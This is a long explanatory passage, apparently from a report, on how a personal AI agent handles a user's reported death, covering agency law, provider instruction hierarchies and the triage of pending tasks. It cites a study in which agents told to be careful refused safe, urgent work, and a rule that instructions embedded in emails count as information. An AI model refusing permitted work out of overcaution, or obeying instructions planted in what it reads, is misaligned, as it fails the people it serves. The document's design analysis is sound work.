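| Found alive | The user passes a strong identity check after a report or confirmation | Cancel any handover, cut off anyone who gained access, and show the user what happened | The user reviews the held tasks and restarts the agent |

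Ana's agent would have run normally on 5 May, since a day's silence is too short to matter. Her daughter's message on 7 May would have changed the agent's status to "reported dead", in time to stop the email to Ana's brother the next day. Confirmation might have come a few weeks later, but it would have established only that Ana was dead, without giving her daughter any right to instruct the agent.

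If a report remains unconfirmed and the user is still silent, the agent should stay paused. Resuming automatically after 30 days would be dangerous, because a family waiting for an overdose investigation might not have a death certificate by then. The provider should have a person review these cases.

If the user is found alive, the agent should go through the paused tasks with them before running any, because circumstances may have changed. For example, a flight hold may have expired or a share price may have moved. The agent should also write to everyone it told about the death to say that the user is alive.

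Social Security's procedure for correcting false death records is a useful model. Staff interview the person face to face, check their proof of identity, remove the false record and give them a letter to show to banks and other organisations.

An agent should keep any false death report, along with its source and the reason for rejecting it, so that the same message cannot shut it down again. The US Social Security Administration's Office of Inspector General reviewed 175 corrections to death records and found that in 78 of them staff had not properly documented why the agency had recorded or removed the death. Without that information, staff are less prepared if another death report arrives for the same person.

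### When the user is alive but incapacitated

A user in a coma is as silent as a dead one, but needs different things from the agent. If Ana had been in intensive care on 7 May, stopping her rent payment or cancelling her prescription could have harmed her. She might also have recovered and wanted her agent back as she left it.

Incapacity therefore has to be established separately from death, with its own evidence, which might be a doctor's statement or a court's appointment of a guardian. Flanagan and colleagues want a standard way to verify both incapacity and death, and Hu and Long would let guardians suspend a death claim while the user is incapacitated. Neither paper explains how an agent should handle someone who can make decisions on some days but not on others.

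If a relative reports that the user is in hospital, the agent should record that without changing the user's status to "reported dead". It should hold off on new commitments, continue essential payments the user had already approved, and find out who may make decisions for the user. It should also keep the memory private, because the user is still alive and may come home and read it.

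## Working out what authority the agent has left

After Ana died on 4 May, her agent could still spend her money because her passwords and payment permissions still worked, but it may not have had the authority to do so. A human agent's authority ordinarily ends when the person they act for dies, though courts and legislatures disagree about exactly when. They have barely begun to consider whether the rule covers software.

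### When a human agent's authority ends

A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown them. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider, such as a seller, to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. An agent who has lost actual authority can therefore still commit the principal to a deal.

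Under the older common-law rule, an agent's authority ends the moment the person they represent dies, even if nobody involved knows. Chest of Books' *Revocation Of Broker's Authority Part 7*, a reproduction of an old legal text, cites the Vermont case of Davis v. Windsor Savings Bank. The bank had paid money to a man's agent without knowing the man had died, and the administrator of his estate recovered the money from the bank.

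A principal's death ended an agent's authority without any notice, which was harsher on outsiders than the rule for firing an agent. A living principal who ended an agent's authority had to tell the people the agent had dealt with and publish a notice for everyone else, according to Chest of Books' *Sec 279 Termination Of Agent's Authority*.

Sometimes this left a seller with nobody to sue. In the English case of Smout v Ilbery (1842), a woman kept buying meat on her husband's credit after he had died abroad, because the news had not reached her. The court held that she did not have to pay for it. In Blades v Free (1829), the court had already held that a dead man's executor did not have to pay for goods supplied in similar circumstances.

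American law has partly moved away from this. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, summaries of case law that courts often follow but that are not law. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains that the second Restatement of Agency, from 1958, still ended authority at death "without notice" to the agent, with some exceptions. Under section 3.07 of the third, in the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. The termination also takes effect against an outsider once that outsider has notice.

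Notice is broader than knowledge because it includes facts a person has reason to know. An agent that monitors its user's mailbox might have notice as soon as a condolence email arrives, even if it files the email without inferring that the user has died. Under Section 3.09, authority also ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action.

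Section 2356 of California's Civil Code, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces it, keeps the old rule that an agent's power ends when the principal dies. But if someone deals with the agent in good faith and without actual knowledge of the death, the transaction still binds the principal's heirs and other successors. Montana's law comes from the same nineteenth-century source but is worded differently. According to the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), death ends the agency only as to people who have notice of it.

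The table applies these rules to the $310 appliance that Ana's agent bought on 5 May, as if the agent were human. It also shows what would have happened if the agent had bought it on 8 May, the day after her daughter's message.

| Rule | When authority ends | Purchase on 5 May | Same purchase on 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older common law | 4 May, when Ana dies | The estate need not pay | The estate need not pay |
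| Restatement (Third) | 7 May, when the agent has notice | The estate must pay | The estate must pay if the seller reasonably believed the agent could still buy |
| California | 4 May, but with protection for outsiders | The estate must pay if the seller acted in good faith and did not know | The same |
| Montana | When each person has notice | The estate must pay | The estate probably must pay if the seller had no notice |

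In California, then, Ana's estate would probably have to pay the $310, and the executor's best remedy may be the shop's ordinary returns policy. The California rule depends on what the seller knew, so a purchase could bind the estate even if the agent knew Ana was dead. The agent should not assume the law will cancel whatever it does without authority.

When each person learned of the death can determine who pays. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 35.501* covers agents of people serving with the armed forces. An agent's good-faith acts still bind the estate if the agent did not know of the death, and the agent can sign a sworn statement saying so. An AI agent cannot swear to anything, but its provider can log when the first report of the death arrived, what form it took, and what the agent did next. The log should also include any earlier message that mentioned the death.

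Some human agents keep their power after the principal dies because they have a stake of their own. For example, a borrower might authorise a lender to sell the collateral if the borrower does not repay the loan. Both California's statute and the Restatement make exceptions for such arrangements. A personal AI agent has no loan or property to protect, so the exception is unlikely to apply to it.

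### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney authorises one person to act for another, often over money or property. Families often arrange a durable power of attorney for a parent with dementia because it remains valid if the person who granted it loses the capacity to make decisions, but it still ends when that person dies.

Section 3.08 of the Restatement lets a written document preserve an agent's authority despite the principal's incapacity, but section 3.07 has no equivalent for death. Section 4152 of California's Probate Code also ends the authority when the principal dies, except for specific powers that a statute extends past death. For instance, a person with authority over health care may still be able to decide on organ donation and the disposal of the body.

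Suppose Ana had given her daughter a durable power of attorney over her finances. If Ana had been in a coma on 7 May, her daughter could have told the agent to pay the rent. But the power of attorney ended when Ana died, so it no longer gave her daughter any control over the money. Relatives can easily miss this because the document looks as valid as it did before.

An agent that accepts instructions from someone with a power of attorney should record that this permission ends when the user dies. The agent should stop accepting those instructions once it receives a credible report of the death, even if the report comes from the person who holds the power.

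Ana's one-page instruction sheet has the same limitation. Under the US rules, she could not extend the agent's authority past her death just by writing that it should continue.

### Laws that require urgent work to continue

The Restatement's rule causes a problem when urgent work is under way and no executor is in office. A human agent who learns of the death loses actual authority at once, and section 3.07 makes no exception for work that would be dangerous to abandon. Some other countries require the agent to deal with such work.

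Article 1991 of the French Civil Code requires an agent, if there is danger in delay, to finish what was already under way when the principal died. It does not cover new business, even if that would be useful.

Under section 672 of the German Civil Code, in case of doubt, the principal's death does not end the agent's mandate. If the mandate does end, perhaps because the two had agreed that it would, the agent must still continue the work where delay would be dangerous, until the heir can make other arrangements. The law treats the mandate as continuing for that purpose.

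Under section 209 of the Indian Contract Act, when a principal dies, the agent must take all reasonable steps on behalf of the principal's representatives to protect and preserve the interests entrusted to the agent. The duty is to preserve those interests rather than to complete unfinished tasks, so it could involve cancelling a transaction as well as carrying one out.

The dog's kennel booking ends on 8 May, and a human agent acting for Ana would probably have to act on it under any of these laws. The duty would apply in France because the arrangements were already under way and leaving them unfinished would clearly be dangerous. In Germany, the agent would have to keep the dog safe until an heir could take over. In India, the dog's care would presumably count as an interest that Ana had entrusted to the agent. None of the three laws would oblige an agent to make her $50 donation or keep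 posting on social media.

The law partly protects a person who carries out these duties. An agent in California that extends the kennel stay has no such duty or protection, although in states with the relevant part of the Uniform Probate Code, an executor can later approve acts that would have been proper for an executor. If a developer copies the European or Indian approach, the agent should first ask a person to act, then do only what is necessary and record the cost. The difficult part is deciding which pending tasks are urgent enough to act on.

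### Whether any of this applies to software

The Restatement's definition of agency requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states explicitly that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent". Indian law appears to exclude them too. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, argues that the Contract Act's rules on who can be an agent seem to assume a natural person, and that an AI system cannot make a contract for itself or be sued.

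#### The agent as the user's tool

If an AI agent is not a legal agent, it may be a tool. The most important recent support for this view comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The court thought Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its site without authorisation, whether or not users had agreed.

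On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court concluded that end users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, using their own computers. Patel summarises the principle as "AI is a tool, not a person". The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling because users operate the assistant, not Perplexity.

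On this view, Ana was responsible for what her agent did while she was alive, and her estate is the obvious candidate for that responsibility after her death. But nobody was operating the agent on 5 May. Dots and Gemini Spark also run on their providers' cloud computers, so the court's point about users' own computers applies less well to them. If a provider keeps an agent running after learning that its user is dead, a court might decide that the provider is operating it. The ruling concerned computer-access laws at an early stage of the case and did not decide who is responsible for an agent's contracts.

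The tool view also complicates the $310 purchase. California protects outsiders who deal with "an agent", so if Ana's AI was only a tool, the seller might not be able to rely on that protection. The seller could instead turn to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act, which Patel cites. Under these laws, a contract is not invalid merely because software formed it.

Under those laws, a contract can be formed without a human clicking the button, but they leave open whether a dead person can agree to buy something. A court could find that Ana agreed in advance when she gave the agent permission to spend. It could equally find that her permission ended when she died, so the seller must refund the money and take back the appliance. The first finding seems fairer to a seller who had no way of knowing she had died, and it matches California's existing rule for human agents.

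#### Borrowing from agency law

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law and the economics of delegation are useful even for agents that are not people. Anyone who delegates a task faces similar problems, because the agent knows things the principal does not, has discretion over how to do the task, and may serve somebody else's interests. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, whether it may delegate to other agents, or who pays for any harm.

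Death makes these omissions worse because the user can no longer fill them in. Agency law at least supplies a default, which is that the agent must stop once it has notice of the death. Kolt also warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering, and they oppose applying it directly to AI agents. Some of that engineering could go into the application programming interface (API), the set of rules through which an agent's software communicates with a shop or bank. After a user dies, for example, a payment API could reject new purchases once the provider records a credible report of the death. The block would work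 even if the language model had misunderstood the report.

Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), identifies two further problems. One is loyalty. Suppose an agent finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to the principal. After a user dies, the provider has a simpler conflict of interest, because it can keep collecting the subscription for as long as the agent runs. Providers should not let that income influence how quickly they act on a report of a death.

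The other problem is disclosure. Agency law encourages agents to reveal whom they represent, so that outsiders can decide whether to deal with that person. If Ana's agent sent an email after 7 May without mentioning her death, it would mislead the recipient about whom it represents.

Even if a court applied agency law to a software agent by analogy, the agent would have no money to pay damages. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent who has permission to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50. With a software agent, the court could hold the estate responsible to an innocent seller, but the executor would then need a person or company to recover the loss from.

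#### Shared control and the provider's responsibility

In *Agents Aren't Agents*, a draft on Cheong's website, Cheong and colleagues object that comparing an AI agent to a human agent hides how trainers, hosts and developers share control with the user. A human agent owes loyalty to one principal, but a developer's instructions to an AI agent can override the user's.

The draft also considers whether the AI could be a subagent, meaning a helper that the provider appoints to work for the user. It rejects this because a subagent must be personally liable to the user and put the user's interests ahead of the provider's, and an AI agent can do neither reliably. According to the draft, the only plausible arrangement is for the provider to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does.

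The view that the provider is Ana's legal agent is the most useful of the three for an executor, because the provider has money and can turn the AI off. Under the Restatement, the provider's authority would have ended when it had notice of her death, so it would have a good defence for the 5 May purchase and a poor one for anything the AI bought on 8 May.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), which Patel discusses, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case supports holding companies responsible for the AI systems they deploy, although Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline and a personal agent speaks for its user.

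Ana's daughter told the agent, not the provider, about the death. It is unclear whether this counts as notice to the provider, but it probably should if the provider offers the agent as the normal way to contact it. Providers should send every report of a death to a human employee. Until they do, relatives should also write to the provider directly and keep a copy.

Providers can use their terms of service to reduce what they owe. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists compulsory arbitration, caps on liability and waivers of class actions. Special statutes stop estate agents and financial advisers from contracting out of their duties, but no such statutes cover most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email. Even without such terms, an executor may struggle to prove whether the model, the developer's prompt or an old instruction from Ana caused a particular loss. Companies that expect lawsuits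 might discard the logs that would show the cause.

The draft mentions proposals to shift the burden of proof or to impose strict liability, which would make the provider pay without proof of fault. Strict liability makes most sense for what the agent does after the provider has received a credible report of the user's death. Before that, the provider would be liable for acts that followed a death it could not have known about.

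### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic let instruct a model

AI companies also have rules about whose instructions a model should follow. These rules can't create legal authority, but they influence what an agent does when a relative messages it.

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Each instruction has an authority level, and the model should give priority to the higher level when instructions conflict (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*).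 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous version and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

The ranking depends on where an instruction comes from. If Ana's daughter types into Ana's account, her message ranks as the user's, although she has no legal authority over the estate. An executor who has that authority but cannot sign in has no place in the ranking. A developer can correct this mismatch by adding a higher-level instruction to pause the agent when someone reports Ana's death. A message from Ana's phone should not override that instruction.

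Some of the Spec's new rules on memory would help even without such an instruction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that the model must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If Ana's sheet forbids sending the email to her brother, the agent should not send it because of a note suggesting that she secretly wanted to reconcile.

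The article also describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. After the user dies and can no longer answer, the agent should leave the payment alone and refer the question to someone entitled to decide. KIberblick notes OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may consider what a user would think on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". An agent with 300 notes about Ana could make a persuasive guess about what she would have wanted done with her shares, but under this principle the guess would not be permission to sell them.

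Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. It lets three groups instruct Claude: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on the model), and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, though the ranking isn't strict. A person's role in the conversation determines their group, so a relative using Ana's account would again look like the user.

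Claude should treat instructions inside emails and documents as information, not as commands it has to obey. For example, if Ana's daughter emailed the agent saying that Ana had died and telling it to transfer her savings, the agent could take the death seriously and pause without making the transfer.

The constitution appears to have no rule specifically for a user's death, but it does cover unattended work. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek human attention before continuing. For a user like Ana, who lived alone, this could apply to a recurring task weeks before anyone confirmed her death.

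## Deciding which pending tasks to stop, finish or hand over

On 7 May, Ana's agent learns from her daughter that Ana has died. Ten tasks are pending, and nobody will have authority over them until the court appoints an executor on 29 June. The agent should pause all of them by default, but still carry out urgent acts that protect a person, an animal or property.

Pausing a task means keeping it from having any new effect, which sometimes requires action. For example, a free trial may be set to become a paid subscription on Friday unless somebody cancels it. The agent therefore needs to work out what will happen with each task if nobody does anything.

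### Why the agent should pause by default

While Ana was alive, she could notice and correct the agent's misunderstandings. Hu and Fangting point out that after a user dies, nobody notices or corrects the agent when it drifts from what that person wanted. They are writing about blockchain agents that no company can switch off, but an ordinary agent has the same problem until somebody steps in.

A mistaken pause is also usually easier to repair than a mistaken action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: those that have no effect, those the agent's principal can fully restore, those a further step can make good at a known cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the principal can bring that state back without anyone else's help,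 and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They class sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

By this test, many ordinary actions become harder to undo when the user dies, because the user can no longer reverse them. Ana could have returned the $310 appliance within a few days. Her executor takes office 55 days after the purchase, so if the shop allows 30 days for returns, the deadline will have passed by 4 June.

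Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they provisionally labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones. But 67 of the 73 that differed moved the tool to a class for effects that are harder to undo.

An executor can restart a paused task after reading about it. Nobody can do the equivalent for an email that has already gone out.

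### What a pause can break

Pausing a task can do as much damage as continuing it. If the agent stops paying for heating in an empty house in January, the pipes could burst. If it stops ordering an elderly parent's medication, the parent could end up in hospital. An executor who restarts either task two months later cannot undo the harm.

Banks have faced this problem with dead customers' automatic payments. BankersOnline's *ACH Debits After Notice of Death* (2004) answers a question about a bank that had learned about six months earlier that a customer was dead. No relative had come forward, and seven automatic payments a month were draining the account. The president of a regional payments association had warned that returning payments for insurance, the house or utilities might seriously harm the beneficiaries. BankersOnline advised the bank to verify the death, send the estate a list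 of the regular payments, and then start returning them. In a later answer, BankersOnline (2011) suggested first asking the estate's representative or a relative which payments protected the home.

An AI agent can also be too cautious to make a necessary phone call. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested seven models on 144 simulated office tasks. The agent lacked information or permission it needed in 120 of them, but had everything it needed in the other 24, so the correct choice was to proceed.

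With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o went ahead with almost half of the hazardous tasks and completed 19 of the 24 safe ones. When prompted to be careful, it blocked more of the hazardous tasks but completed only one safe one. The best results came from adding a separate program that checked each action before it ran. This setup blocked 90% of the hazardous tasks and completed 22 of the safe ones. The test was small, and newer models have replaced those in it. Still, if a developer only tells an agent to be careful because its user has died, the agent may not do even safe, urgent tasks such as phoning the kennel. The exception for urgent acts needs to be part of the software that controls the agent's tools.

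California law offers a model for how narrow that exception should be. Under Public.Law's *Probate Code section 8400*, nobody can administer an estate until the court's appointment takes effect, but the person named as executor in the will may already pay for the funeral and do what is needed to maintain and preserve the estate. Ana's agent should have no more freedom over her property than the executor she named. Because the statute covers the estate, the agent's exception also has to cover tasks that could harm other people if missed, such as a delivery of medicine.

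The agent may therefore act without instructions only to prevent serious harm to a person, an animal or property that the user was looking after. It may do so only if the harm is likely to happen before anyone with authority can step in and no living person has agreed to deal with it. The agent should do the least that will prevent the harm, stay within a spending limit the provider set in advance, and record the cost. Some countries place a similar duty on human agents, but California does not, so the provider should expect to cover the cost if the executor objects.

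The agent often won't need to spend anything. A kennel that knows a dog's owner has died will probably keep the dog for a few more days and bill someone later.

### Five questions, in order

The agent can put each pending task through the same questions.

1. Would delay cause serious harm before somebody with authority can act? If not, the task waits, and the remaining questions only affect what the agent tells people. The agent should also consider what the delay would do if the report of the death is false.
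2. Can the act be undone? Extending a kennel booking costs a little money. Agreeing to let a vet put the dog down is final, so a person has to decide.
3. Does an existing contract bind the estate? If it does, somebody will have to deal with it, but that person may prefer to negotiate or to pay compensation instead of performing it.
4. Did the purpose die with the user? A gym class or a refill of the user's own prescription has no further use. The agent should mark such tasks as finished, and list any refund the executor could claim.
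5. Can a living person take over? That person has taken over only when they say so, and an unanswered message does not count. If nobody accepts before the harm would happen, and the act can be undone, the agent does the minimum itself.

Of Ana's ten tasks, only the dog's care gets past the first question.

### Offers and contracts

An unaccepted offer normally ends when the person who made it dies. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1587* gives California's version of the rule. Ana's $7,500 offer for the car was still unanswered when she died on 4 May, so it ended that day. If the seller says yes on 10 May, there is ordinarily no contract.

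The agent must not follow up on the user's offer to the seller. A new message could look like a new offer, and the estate might have to honour it, because California protects people who deal with an agent in good faith without knowing of the death. A seller who accepted the original offer before hearing of the death might claim the same protection, and it is uncertain who would win.

An offer also ends if the person who received it dies. In *Watts v. Dickerson* (Thompson, 1984), an injured woman died before accepting a $25,000 settlement offer. The California Court of Appeal applied general contract principles and held that the administrators of her estate could not accept it. So an agent cannot accept a job, price or settlement offered to its user before the user died.

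Before telling anyone that a deal is off, the agent should look for a deposit or holding fee, because payment can keep an offer open after the user's death. An option is a promise to keep an offer open. In Bard v. Kent (1942), the Supreme Court of California explained that an option nobody paid for ends when the person who gave it dies. If somebody did pay, the option is a contract that binds the successors of the person who gave it.

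Most contracts the user had already made bind the estate, even if they lose money. *In Re the Estate of Burke* (Seawell, 1926) concerned a California builder who died with two building contracts partly finished. The administrator completed them at a loss of $6,894.17, and a creditor objected because the estate could no longer pay its debts in full. The court charged the loss to the estate, but said that an administrator who carries on the dead person's business without authorisation, or makes new contracts, does so at their own risk. An agent that runs a small online shop should therefore take no new orders, although the estate may still have to fill the old ones.

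Death discharges a contract for personal work unless somebody else could do the work equally well. Seawell's examples of personal work include an author writing a particular book, an artist painting a particular picture, a doctor treating a patient, and a lawyer advising a client.

The death of the person paying for the work can end a contract too. The singer Nat King Cole hired Brian Farnon as his musical director for a year from August 1964, with a guaranteed minimum of $25,000. Cole died the following February, and Farnon sued the estate for the unpaid $13,100. The court held in *Farnon v. Cole* (1968) that the contract had ended because it depended on Cole being there to perform. A user's death might also end a contract with a personal assistant or singing teacher, but probably not one with a roofer.

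### Checks, transfers and share orders

Section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that US states adopt, lets a bank keep paying from a customer's account until it knows the customer has died and has had a reasonable chance to act. Even after it knows, for ten days after the date of death it may pay checks the customer wrote on or before that date. California's version is in Public.Law's *Commercial Code section 4405*. For Ana, the ten days end on 14 May.

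The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes alongside its version of the law, explains why. People usually write checks to pay a debt immediately, and there is almost never a reason not to pay them. Making every holder of a check file a claim with the estate would be a useless formality. The executor may still recover the money from whoever cashed the check.

The comment limits the ten days to checks "as distinguished from other items", so they do not apply to electronic transfers. The definition of "item" in Public.Law's *Commercial Code section 4104* also leaves out card slips and the payment orders that banks use for funds transfers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, the sender's death does not cancel a payment order unless the bank knows of the death and has a reasonable chance to act before accepting the order. That rule mainly concerns wires and business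 transfers, since a federal statute covers most consumer payments.

In *Returning Transactions on a Deceased Person*, on a forum for bankers, Burnett (2011) writes that a customer's authorisation for automatic debits, which companies collect themselves, ends at death if the account has no other owner. The bank should then return the debits with the code R15, for "account owner deceased", though Burnett acknowledges that banks sometimes let home insurance and utility payments through.

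A bank that has not heard of Ana's death may well send her $1,900 rent, but once it knows, it has no ten-day period in which it can still do so. The agent could not gain those ten days by having the bank send a paper check on 7 May, because Ana would not have written the check by the date she died.

Stopping a check takes much less authority than paying one. According to the official comment, any surviving relative who claims an interest in the account can tell the bank not to pay, and the bank does not have to examine the claim. Ana's daughter could therefore block a check on 7 May, more than seven weeks before an executor could write one. An agent that pauses tasks by default has much the same bias toward stopping.

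Brokers are stricter still. E*TRADE cancels open orders and stops bill payments once it has reviewed the death certificate, according to its page *Notifying us of someone's death*. In BrokeAndBroker's *Trading After Death*, a securities lawyer argues that firms should generally cancel open orders and block trading as soon as they learn of the death. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, explains in *When a Brokerage Account Holder Dies* that generally nobody can buy, sell or transfer anything until they have established legal authority and the firm has opened a new account.

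If Ana's agent has been watching the share price and would place the sell order itself, pausing the agent will prevent the sale. If it has already placed the order, the broker will sell the 200 shares when the price meets the order's terms, even if the agent is paused. The handover has to make clear which of these applies.

An earlier conversation with the client is not a safe reason to trade after the client's death, and neither is a relative's request. *Broker Didn't Know His Client Died* describes a Wells Fargo broker who entered stop-loss orders, which sell shares if the price falls to a set level, in a dead client's account. The firm's internal review found that the broker had discussed the orders with the client and did not know of the death, but Wells Fargo fired him and FINRA sanctioned him.

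In another case, a Texas broker kept a dead client's account active for 14 months at the widow's request, with nine trades worth almost $130,000 and eight withdrawals totalling $85,000. InvestmentNews' *SEC rejects Texas advisor's 'moral obligation' defense* (2025) reports that the broker claimed a "moral obligation" to help the widow, but the Securities and Exchange Commission upheld a six-month suspension and a $10,000 fine. The broker had also hidden the death from the firm, which made the misconduct more serious. An agent that sold Ana's shares because her daughter needed money for the funeral would make a similar mistake.

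### Ana's ten tasks

The table shows what the agent should do on 7 May, when it has a credible report of Ana's death but no confirmation.

| Task | Action | Reason | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, $1,900 | Hold the transfer | The lease probably binds the estate, but somebody can pay late | Her daughter and the landlord, then the executor |
| Prescription refill | Stop it | Only Ana could use it, and she can restart it if she is alive | Her daughter, then the pharmacy after confirmation |
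| Flight hold, $640 | Let it lapse, or release it if it would turn into a purchase | Only Ana could use the seat | The airline if the hold needs releasing, then the executor |
| Sale of 200 shares | Place no order, and flag any order already with the broker | Nobody has authority to sell | Her daughter, who can notify the broker, then the executor |
| Car offer, $7,500 | Send no follow-up and agree to nothing | The offer ended when Ana died | The seller, then the executor |
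| Email to her brother | Leave it unsent and unaltered | Nobody can recall it, but somebody can send it later | The executor |
| The dog | Ask her daughter to take over, and ask the kennel to extend the stay if she cannot | Delay could harm the dog | Her daughter and the kennel, the same day |
| Report for a client | Keep the draft and send nothing | The work may be personal to Ana | The client, then the executor |
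| Charity, $50 a month | Stop it | Waiting does little harm | The executor |
| Social media posts | Stop them at once | Nobody can take back what people have read | The executor |

The agent should write to outsiders as an AI, not as Ana. It should say that a relative has reported her death and that nobody has confirmed it yet. The landlord, the client and the seller need no further details. If the report turns out to be false, the agent will have to write to each of them again, which is one reason to contact few people.

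#### The email to Ana's brother

The agent has serious reasons to send the email. Ana decided to send it and chose the date, so the agent would only be carrying out her decision. It may be the last thing her brother hears from her. If the agent holds it back, whoever takes over may have taken sides in the quarrel and could decide never to send it.

The case for waiting is stronger. The executor can still deliver the email in July, but nobody can take it back after 8 May. Ana may have scheduled it for later in the week to give herself time to change her mind. Her brother would also find it painful to receive an invitation to call her four days after her death, especially if he had not yet heard the news.

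Waiting to send the email could make him miss the funeral if he hasn't heard about the death. Her daughter or another relative can phone him with the news, so he does not need the email for that.

The agent shouldn't decide whether to send the email based on its content, for example by sending an apology but holding back an accusation, because it knows only Ana's side of the quarrel. It should preserve the exact text, the scheduled time and any record of Ana's approval, so that the executor can see what she intended and nobody can change the email unnoticed. If Ana wrote the one-page instruction sheet, the agent should follow it and leave the email unsent. A message that she meant to go out after her death would raise different questions.

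#### The rent, the report and the shares

If Ana's rent is due on the first of the month, the June payment will be 28 days late when the executor takes office. The estate might owe a late fee, and an unsympathetic landlord could make threats. These harms are real, but money can repair them, and Ana lived alone, so nobody will lose their home while the rent is unpaid. If her will names an executor, that person may be able to pay sooner, since keeping her belongings safe could count as preserving the estate. The answer would change if a disabled partner or a child still lived in the flat.

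What the agent should do with the client's report depends on how much of it Ana had done. If only delivery remained, the estate may be entitled to the fee, and the executor will probably want to send the report. If the client was paying for Ana's own judgement, her death probably ended the contract. In that case, an agent that wrote the missing half and sent it under her name would deceive the client about what they were buying. The agent should not deliver even a finished report on its own initiative, because Ana might have wanted to look at it once more. It should tell the client what has happened before the deadline so that they can make other plans.

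Pausing the sale of the shares feels risky because the price could reach Ana's target in May and fall back before 29 June. A $10 change in the share price would gain or lose the estate $2,000. Neither the agent nor the executor can reliably predict which way the price will move, but the executor has the authority to take the risk.

#### The dog

The kennel booking ends the day after Ana's daughter gets in touch, so the agent should raise it in its first reply to her. It should ask whether she can collect the dog on Friday or wants the kennel to keep it longer. If she has not answered shortly before the kennel closes on Thursday, the agent should call the kennel, explain what has happened and ask for the shortest extension it offers. The agent should pay only if the kennel refuses to wait for the money.

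Ana's daughter may well be distracted that evening and could easily miss a single line about the dog at the bottom of a list of ten tasks.

### The handover record

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that whenever an agent stops, it should record the time, the action it blocked, the condition it could not meet, the user's message at that point, what it did instead and the result. When it hands a task to a person, it should also explain what that person needs to decide. Here the message that triggered the stop came from Ana's daughter, so the record should include that message. An executor who arrives seven weeks later also needs to know what has happened since.

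The entry for Ana's rent could look like this.

| What to record | Entry for the rent |
|---|---|
| The task and who approved it | A transfer of $1,900, approved by Ana |
| How it stood at the pause | The next payment had not gone out |
| Why it stopped | Her daughter reported the death on 7 May, and nobody had authority to continue |
| What happens if nobody acts | The rent becomes overdue, and the landlord may charge a fee |
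| Who knows | Her daughter and the landlord, with the time of each message and any reply |
| What somebody must decide | Whether to pay, negotiate or end the lease |
| What to check before restarting | Whether anyone has already paid |

The last line matters because other people will have made changes during the pause. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file that somebody had since changed. Restoring the whole earlier version erased the other person's work every time. A method that compared the versions kept that work, and left the file unchanged when the two edits overlapped. Restarting a task carries a similar risk. If Ana's daughter paid the June rent herself, a transfer that resumes on 29 June will pay it a second time.

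The agent should therefore restart tasks one at a time, after the executor has approved each. It should never make up missed runs, because Ana's followers could then get seven weeks of daily posts in one afternoon.

The record also has to cover what the agent did after Ana died but before it learned of her death. It should list the $310 purchase on 5 May, with the order number and the last date for returning it, and the posts that went out on 5 and 6 May. The agent should not delete those posts, because people have already seen them and the executor may want to know exactly what appeared.

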